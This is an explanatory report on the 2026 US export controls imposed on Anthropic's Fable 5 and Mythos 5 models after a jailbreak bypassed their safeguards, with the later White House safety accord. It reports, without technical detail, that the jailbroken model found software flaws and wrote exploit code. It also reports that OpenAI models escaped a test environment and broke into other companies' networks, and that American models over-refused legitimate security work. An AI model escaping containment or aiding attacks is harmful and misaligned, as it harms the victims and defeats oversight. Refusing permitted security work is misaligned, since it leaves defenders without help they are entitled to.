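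The British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and warned that it probably could not prevent jailbreaks altogether. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to catch, and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help do so. Anthropic selected and published these results itself, and most concern universal jailbreaks, so they are a poor guide to how many narrower ones a determined tester might find.

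### The calls of June 11 and 12

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models.

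Accounts of the next day differ. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning before Friday, June 12, when officials demanded that it fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Commerce gave it 90 minutes, the source said. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Politico report that senior officials, including Bessent and Lutnick, spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the same Politico report, in which the administration's side described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

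Both accounts could be true, since a 90-minute deadline could have come at the end of a long day of calls. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had only about a day to answer a concern that the government had apparently not raised during its own tests.

### What Lutnick wrote on June 12

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, the instrument Commerce had used against Nvidia's chip exports the year before, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) pointed out. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick required a licence to send or release the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied until further notice, and he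 threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in Commerce's export regulations, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

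The letter contained very little explanation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Lutnick did not identify the military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. He also gave no technical details of the danger, though he did explain how to apply for a licence. A concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not by itself explain why Anthropic would need a licence to serve a hospital in Canada.

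Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing body, as the office that makes such assessments. If Amazon's report did prompt the letter, officials had about a day to evaluate it, though they could also draw on their earlier tests. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval.

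### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter allowed access only to American citizens and permanent residents. If an engineer in Ohio logs in to Claude with an e-mail address and a company credit card, neither shows whether she qualifies or is, for example, a Canadian on a work visa. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

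Anthropic said the only way to be sure of complying was to disable the models for all customers. It had taken both offline by 10 p.m. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for. But those organisations employed foreign nationals too, so each would have had to check its staff before anyone could safely log in. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so if read literally, it required the company to deny some of its engineers access to a model that officials wanted it to fix.

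### Recklessness or a narrow flaw

Two days after the letter, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials later complained that the company had not responded seriously to the concerns Amazon raised, which suggests that Anthropic's response mattered to them about as much as the vulnerabilities themselves.

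Trust was already low because of a dispute over who could use Anthropic's earlier Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the company named in some press reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

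Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave more detail. With its safeguards bypassed, Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

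Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but if they are right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence would not have denied it anything in Amazon's report. The government has a better argument about the risk of later bypasses. Anthropic had said that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. Even if the first bypass was harmless, an official could reasonably see its discovery within days of launch as a warning that someone would soon find a worse one.

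According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. Jassy had told Bessent that his worries applied to every frontier developer, but Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models.

The bypass also does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. The dispute over foreign partners and Lutnick's stated concern about foreign military intelligence explain it better. Officials may have used a single letter to address two worries, one about Fable's safeguards and one about Mythos's users.

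### Mythos 5 returns to selected users

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said this reduced friction.

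In his second letter, dated June 26 and addressed to Brown, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in the month, so a large share of them, including the foreign ones, were probably still waiting for access.

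Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" on the risks but did not describe it. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if officials mainly wanted to know who the users were, because they could check a list of 100 institutions but not the general public.

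### What Anthropic agreed to on June 30

Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a third letter on June 30. Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed the three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic. The company published a longer and more specific list the same day. The table sets each commitment beside the items in Anthropic's announcement that seem closest to it:

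| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | A new classifier against the reported bypass; quick investigation of serious jailbreaks; new safeguards shared with the government for testing |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models | Early government access to models that advance national security capabilities; Anthropic staff to help the testers; work on a voluntary standard for the industry |
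| Report malicious activity to the government | Notice of significant misuse; threat reports before publication; participation in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws |
| No obvious equivalent | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research |

Anthropic described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The company publicly offered early access to its models, for example, which is not among the three conditions reported from the letter. Lutnick did not make the computing power a condition of Fable's return, although negotiators may have discussed it.

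This distinction is a less reliable guide to what Anthropic can safely refuse than it would be in an ordinary contract, because "work with the government" is vague and Lutnick could later decide that it includes early access. He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane observed that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

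The clearest change to the product was the new classifier, which Anthropic said blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, it said, Fable may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also catches harmless requests more often, so some routine coding and debugging now goes to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why Commerce had to act within a day instead of letting Anthropic fix the problem while Fable stayed online.

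Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. It proposed four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. The scale would give officials and developers a way to discuss whether a flaw justified a recall, though it would not bind Commerce.

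Lutnick announced the decision on X, writing that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was awkward for the administration because Trump's June 2 order had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

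### Customers, allies and foreign staff

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That seems to be the number of people who could have used it, since Fable had been out for only three days. The company did not say how many did. Users lost access for about nineteen days, from the night of June 12 to July 1. Most could use Opus 4.8 instead, but a business that had already rebuilt a product around Fable's abilities had to undo that work or wait.

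Few customers had contracts that covered the government withdrawing a model. Spencer Fane said that service agreements typically offer credits for short outages and may allow termination after long ones, and that the eighteen-day outage fell in between. The firm advised customers to negotiate specific terms for such withdrawals. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23.

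Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. After Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about expanding access to its international partners. This suggests that the government kept some influence over which organisations got access after its formal power to control it had lapsed.

The episode also worried allied governments, because some of their defenders had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. There is no public count of the allied agencies that lost access, or of the foreign employees at Anthropic and its customers whom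 the order covered.

### Questions from Congress and other developers

On June 18 four House members from both parties, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), they asked for the evidence behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls.

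Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators were still asking many of the same questions on August 3. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". They asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and what legal authority officials relied on when they told a developer to change a model and raised the prospect of export controls if it refused.

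The senators worried most that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory, already on a US trade blacklist, had roughly doubled after June 12, but they did not show that the order caused the rise. Their other example concerned overly strict safeguards. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The senators wrote that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused too many of its requests. Anthropic's new classifier could add to that problem if it blocks legitimate security work.

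At Kessler's July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

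No similar letter to another AI developer about a model has become public since June. The House members asked whether Commerce had sent or planned any. In August, the senators named none and described OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 as following "discussions" with the administration. A developer could have received such a letter privately and complied without announcing it, although a shutdown as large as Fable's would be hard to hide.

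Commerce may not need to send another export order. At the hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the June 2 order made early access voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June 2 order's process.

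## Whether access to an AI model counts as an export

When Kessler told Congress that his bureau had the tools to limit the "dissemination" of models, he assumed that a developer disseminates a model by letting foreigners use it. Export law had not worked that way before June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching rules on transfers of sensitive technology to cover "mere usage". For Lutnick's letter to be lawful as applied to an ordinary customer, four things have to be true:

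1. The model is an item that the EAR cover, as "technology" or as software.
2. Anthropic exports or "releases" that item when it answers a prompt.
3. A risk from military intelligence services in a few listed countries can justify a licence requirement for the whole world.
4. Commerce may impose such a requirement on one company by letter.

The government can defend its use of a letter fairly easily. It has the most trouble showing that answering a prompt exports anything.

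### Whether a model is "technology"

The EAR cover nearly everything in the United States and every American item abroad, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An item that is not on the Commerce Control List usually needs no licence, but Commerce can still require one because of who might use it or how. Fable therefore did not have to be on the list, but it did have to be an item, which means a physical good, software or technology, and not a service.

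An AI model counts as technology under ECRA only if it is information necessary to develop, produce or use something. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as technology. Lutnick did not say what Fable and Mythos were necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, and the word presumably refers to engineering models.

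The weights fit the definition better. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called them "the actual technology item itself", and the AI Diffusion Rule had also put them in the technology part of the control list. But weights are arguably more like object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can't readily understand. The difference matters because giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States is not a deemed export.

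The Harvard Law Review suggested another way Anthropic might avoid export controls, since the EAR exempt software that its owner has already made widely available. This argument would suit an open-weight model better, because Anthropic had published a service but kept the weights secret.

### What counts as a release

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code "(but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the country. Under section 734.15, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone conveys either in speech or writing. Lutnick invoked both kinds of export, along with transfers between and within foreign countries, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

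Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. A visitor who walks past a machine has not learned how to build it. Three advisory opinions took a similarly literal approach to cloud computing:

- **January 2009.** A provider that rents out computing capacity is not exporting, provided it does not send the customer controlled software or technology, as DeButts (2014) summarised the opinion.
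- **January 2011.** The provider is not the exporter of the data its customers store, so it needs no deemed-export licence for foreign IT administrators who might see that data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) described this opinion and the one from 2009 as the only formal guidance on cloud computing from any of the main export agencies at the time.
- **November 2014.** A customer who uses an application entirely in the cloud, without downloading it, has not received an export of software. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* quoted a reservation in the opinion, that there might still be an export of technology.

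These opinions do not bind Commerce as a statute would. Under the EAR, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". But cloud companies have built their businesses around the opinions, and Mayer Brown noted that they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

### An engineer, a customer and a copier

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa maintains Fable at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. If she opens the weights and works on them, Anthropic may well have made a deemed export to India. The 2016 rule on potential access protects the company only until she opens the files. The 2011 opinion does not help either, because it concerned customers' data and the weights are Anthropic's own. Anthropic's best argument would be that weights are object code, which it is allowed to share with her in California. That argument would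 not cover sending the weights to a colleague in London, because sending object code abroad is an export.

The engineer's case is therefore the government's best one, but it applies to few people. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Such a control would mainly make it harder for American laboratories to employ foreign researchers.

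Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back a summary. She receives no weights or source code, and the summary doesn't reveal how the model works. Even if Fable counts as software, she uses it without downloading it, as the customers in the 2014 opinion used theirs. If she moves to Ohio on a work visa, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce would have to show a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to find such a release in an exchange like hers.

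Part of this analysis could change if the server were abroad. If Anthropic or a cloud partner ran a copy of Fable in Dublin, the weights would have left the United States, and Commerce could require a licence for that transfer regardless of who later used the model.

Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose a company in Shanghai opens thousands of accounts and sends Fable ten million prompts. If the answers average 500 words, the company has five billion words to train its own model to imitate Fable. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way, so Commerce could cite those warnings against Anthropic.

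The Shanghai company still doesn't have Fable's weights. Its own model has different weights that produce similar behaviour. Harvard Law Review compared distillation to working back from object code to source code, which is slow but possible. The EAR do not treat sharing object code inside the United States as a release of the source code, so the mere possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release either. The comparison applies less well to a company in Shanghai, because the object-code exclusion does not cover exports sent abroad. And once the company has collected the answers, distillation is no longer just a possibility.

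Commerce could argue that the five billion words together are information necessary to develop the imitation. Anthropic would reply that they are useful but not necessary, since developers can train on other text. Commerce might win, but its argument would justify limiting bulk use or banning particular companies, not barring the lawyer in Toronto. It is also unclear whether distillation was the reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a report that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and could distil it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

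### Listed countries and a worldwide requirement

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets Commerce require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Lutnick's concern a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person.

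The provision also covers "diversion", so the government has a reason to look beyond the listed countries. A Russian officer could open an account through a front company in Cyprus, just as smugglers move chips through Malaysia. A requirement covering all foreign persons is harder to call a rule about "specific exports". The order even cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce could have required identity checks, or required a licence only for countries and customers where it saw a real danger of diversion.

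Lutnick's other authority, the power under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) to set interim controls, is broader geographically. Those controls can include informing one person that an export needs a licence, and § 4813(a)(15) separately allows notices to individual companies. So sending a letter to Anthropic alone was not improper in itself.

However, § 4817 applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it could skip it. Kessler admitted in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision, which suggests that Commerce had not followed the process, unless the government had identified the technology earlier. Section 4817 still regulates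 exports and transfers, so it does not solve the problem of the lawyer's prompt.

### The best defence of the order

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a theory that avoids much of the dispute about releases by focusing on the model's answers. If Mythos gives a foreign user instructions for breaking into the software that controls a power station, those instructions may be information necessary for developing or using a cyberweapon. Commerce already controls some hacking tools and the technology for making them. The instructions have plainly reached the user, so nobody has to decide whether he "accessed" the model. The 2014 opinion's reservation about technology allows this reading.

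This theory covers only dangerous answers, so the government needs another argument to justify blocking every answer. It would have to argue that Anthropic cannot apply for a licence for an answer that does not exist yet, and that Fable's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. If both points hold, restricting access was the only dependable way to prevent an illegal export. Rozenshtein noted that this defence depends on whether the filters worked. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* says officials reportedly told Amodei that the NSA had verified the bypass, which gives the government some support on that point.

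Harvard Law Review objected that Lutnick restricted the models by name without identifying the dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help someone build. It added that a model's possible future answers look like "potential access", which Commerce had already excluded. An American engineer could reveal controlled technology to a foreigner on any telephone call, but the law requires a licence for the disclosure, not for the call. The government could reply that the engineer knows what she may not disclose, whereas a jailbroken model may output it anyway. That distinction is fair but doesn't explain a ban on Mythos 5 for trusted users with no record of misuse.

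Commerce might also cite a December 2024 rule on software keys. Under section 734.19(b), a key that lets someone use software needs the same authorisation as the software. Customers reach Fable through an account or an "API key", a code that their programs send with each request. The rule, read literally, might cover that code. But it seems to be about licences for software that customers already have, and nothing in it shows that Commerce meant to abandon its cloud opinions. Citing the rule would also require Commerce to treat Fable as software, which seems inconsistent with relying on a statute about emerging technology.

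Hoefer contrasted two tests for when a model needs controls. Under the first, it needs them if it gives adversaries something they can't already get, and Anthropic argued that Fable did not. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough. The second test might cover almost every frontier model, but Hoefer took it seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. That argument is stronger for published weights than for Fable, which Anthropic switched off within hours. It also applies to distillation, because Anthropic can't switch off somebody else's copy.

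A court might have upheld the order even if it found these arguments weak, because ECRA is exempt from most of the APA and judges usually defer to the government on national security. Forecast International thought Amodei had also weakened Anthropic's position by writing, days before the letter, that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But he was proposing a power with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that does not amount to an admission that Commerce already had such a power without those protections.

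The meaning of "export" is a question of law, on which courts owe the government less deference. ECRA's definition begins with the word "includes", so Commerce could perhaps extend it to remote use by changing its regulations. As of June, Commerce had kept the narrower definition in its regulations but had sent Anthropic a letter that seemed to assume a wider one.

Lutnick let some users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26. According to Semafor, his waiver covered "deemed exports and reexports", so Commerce was still treating an employee's use of the model as something it could license.

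### Other powers the government might have used

Commerce could have put frontier models on the control list. Mayer Brown suggested the "0Y521" series, a temporary category for items Commerce wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. Commerce used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. A published entry with technical thresholds would have applied to every developer and shown them what worried the government. The administration had little interest in doing this after abandoning the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights. A listing also would not have settled whether access to a model counts as an export, because the control list only identifies which items need a licence.

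Emergency sanctions law is better suited to services. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict transactions involving foreign interests after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury's sanctions office already uses it to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia. In discussing the 2014 opinion, Export Law Blog wrote that an American company that lets a user in Iran run its software in the cloud is providing a service that sanctions forbid, even if it isn't exporting the software.

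However, the Berman Amendment, at 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), bars the president from using IEEPA, but not ECRA, to regulate "informational materials", such as books, films and news, even indirectly. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on TikTok partly on this ground. An AI developer could argue that a model's written answers are informational materials too.

The Treasury has traditionally protected only materials that already exist. A model writes its answer after the user asks, so the government would argue the answer is a made-to-order service. The developer could respond that TikTok's users also keep making new videos. No court appears to have decided how the amendment applies to AI. The Treasury has no close equivalent of an "is informed" letter, so it would have needed a different procedure to stop Anthropic overnight.

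Trump's 2019 order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, is a poorer fit. It was meant to keep risky foreign products out of the United States, whereas Lutnick wanted to stop an American product from leaving. The emergency it declared, over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American communications systems, does sound similar to the concern about Mythos. But the order requires officials to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries, so it would not have justified cutting off users in Canada. The Berman Amendment also applies, because the order rests on IEEPA.

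### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a company in San Jose, California, sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, 2026, it sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. It said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

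Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also claimed that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials. The government could have answered the APA claim with ECRA's exemption from that act, so Legion's best chance was probably to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its authority under ECRA. The IEEPA claim would have mattered mainly if the government had defended the order under IEEPA, which Lutnick had not cited.

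Legion was well placed to show harm. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable, and the order covered its Canadian staff directly. It called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would pull ahead while it waited. Anthropic was not a party and only repeated that it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order comes from one side of the case.

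No judge ruled on any of this. Courts sometimes rule on a measure that has ended if the government is likely to repeat it, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. Legion might have used that to continue the case, but it had already regained access to the model it wanted.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act before Lutnick wrote his letter. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets Commerce regulate, alongside exports and transfers. It covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service from a different location than the item. The secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

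Under this definition, the lawyer's use of Fable would count as remote access whether she was in Toronto or Ohio, as long as the server was somewhere else. Nobody would have to prove that she received technology or source code, but Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under ECRA and that its use posed a serious risk. Anthropic could face penalties for providing access without a required licence.

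The bill would also let Commerce notify individual companies that remote access needs a licence. But it leaves § 4817 unchanged, so the emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited would still cover only exports and transfers. A future secretary could rely on the bill's new general power instead. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed before issuing regulations on remote access, but would not need their approval.

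The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (*Remote Access Security Act*, on the legislative tracker The Lobby). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which had held a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, since December 2025 (WTF Vote, *Remote Access Security Act*). The House bill was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and neither bill appears to have become law.

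Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. The Congressional Research Service summary, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, says the bill "broadens the scope" of export controls, which suggests that they don't already cover remote use. This evidence is limited, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

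Commerce's own behaviour suggests that it is not confident it can license remote use directly. For more than a decade it told cloud companies that remote use was generally not an export of software. Even its November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips mainly requires a licence to ship the chips to a data centre, which would have been less necessary if Commerce were sure it could license the use itself.

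## The September 2026 accord and other requests without legal force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed two documents about AI. One is an executive order that requires federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" but places no demands on companies. The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text in which six companies promised to put their models under internal and outside checks. These are substantial commitments, but the government has no obvious way to enforce them.

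### A new official name for AI

The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), changes little in law. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies must use "super intelligence" or "SI" on their websites and in reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They need not revise contracts, grants or regulations already issued. Until a president or Congress decides otherwise, the new name covers the technologies that 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) defines as artificial intelligence, so companies' existing legal duties stay the same.

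A second part of the order, which could matter more, gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should expand or replace the current one. If Congress adopted a different definition, any law that uses the current one might cover different products.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still used "AI" instead of the new term, although Trump had called people who avoid it "the enemy".

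### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six.

The accord makes each developer responsible for the safety of its own technology and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". It set no dates. The companies agreed to some on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026) listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

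| Layer | Its purpose under the accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, with a focus on hacking, biological and chemical threats | A roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Confirm that the controls work and that the company corrects any problems | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
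| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the safeguards work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes what they find | The companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The December dates are mostly for setting things up. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If an auditor hired on December 31 took six months, its first findings would arrive at the end of June 2027, when the company might already have replaced the models the auditor examined.

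The board committee could prove the most useful of the four layers. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A committee of independent directors that hears directly from the safety team might have solved that problem, whereas a team that answers only to executives would not have.

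### Who writes the standards, and what follows if a company ignores them

The White House called the January requirements "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in a statement quoted by Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The wording suggests the companies will write the standards themselves. The six have agreed to meet regularly, so they may settle on a common version, but no agency appears to have the right to approve or reject it.

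Under the accord, a developer apparently writes the standard it is audited against, then chooses and pays the auditor. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. The developer might, for example, require weekly staff reviews of the network activity of models under test. If a model got out on a Tuesday and nobody noticed until the following Monday, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had met its standard.

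The accord has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. The Reuters account of the December statement does not mention any effect on a company's federal contracts or export licences if it misses a deadline. A court is also unlikely to treat the accord as a contract, since the government does not seem to have promised anything in return.

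A broken promise could still cause legal trouble indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their own published privacy policies. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would run a similar risk. A publicly traded developer could also face claims from investors it had misled. Both risks come from false statements, so a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably avoid them. Duball noted that Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

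Basu reported that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" and that Amodei called it only "a start", a phrase Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also used. Sacks, by contrast, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled.

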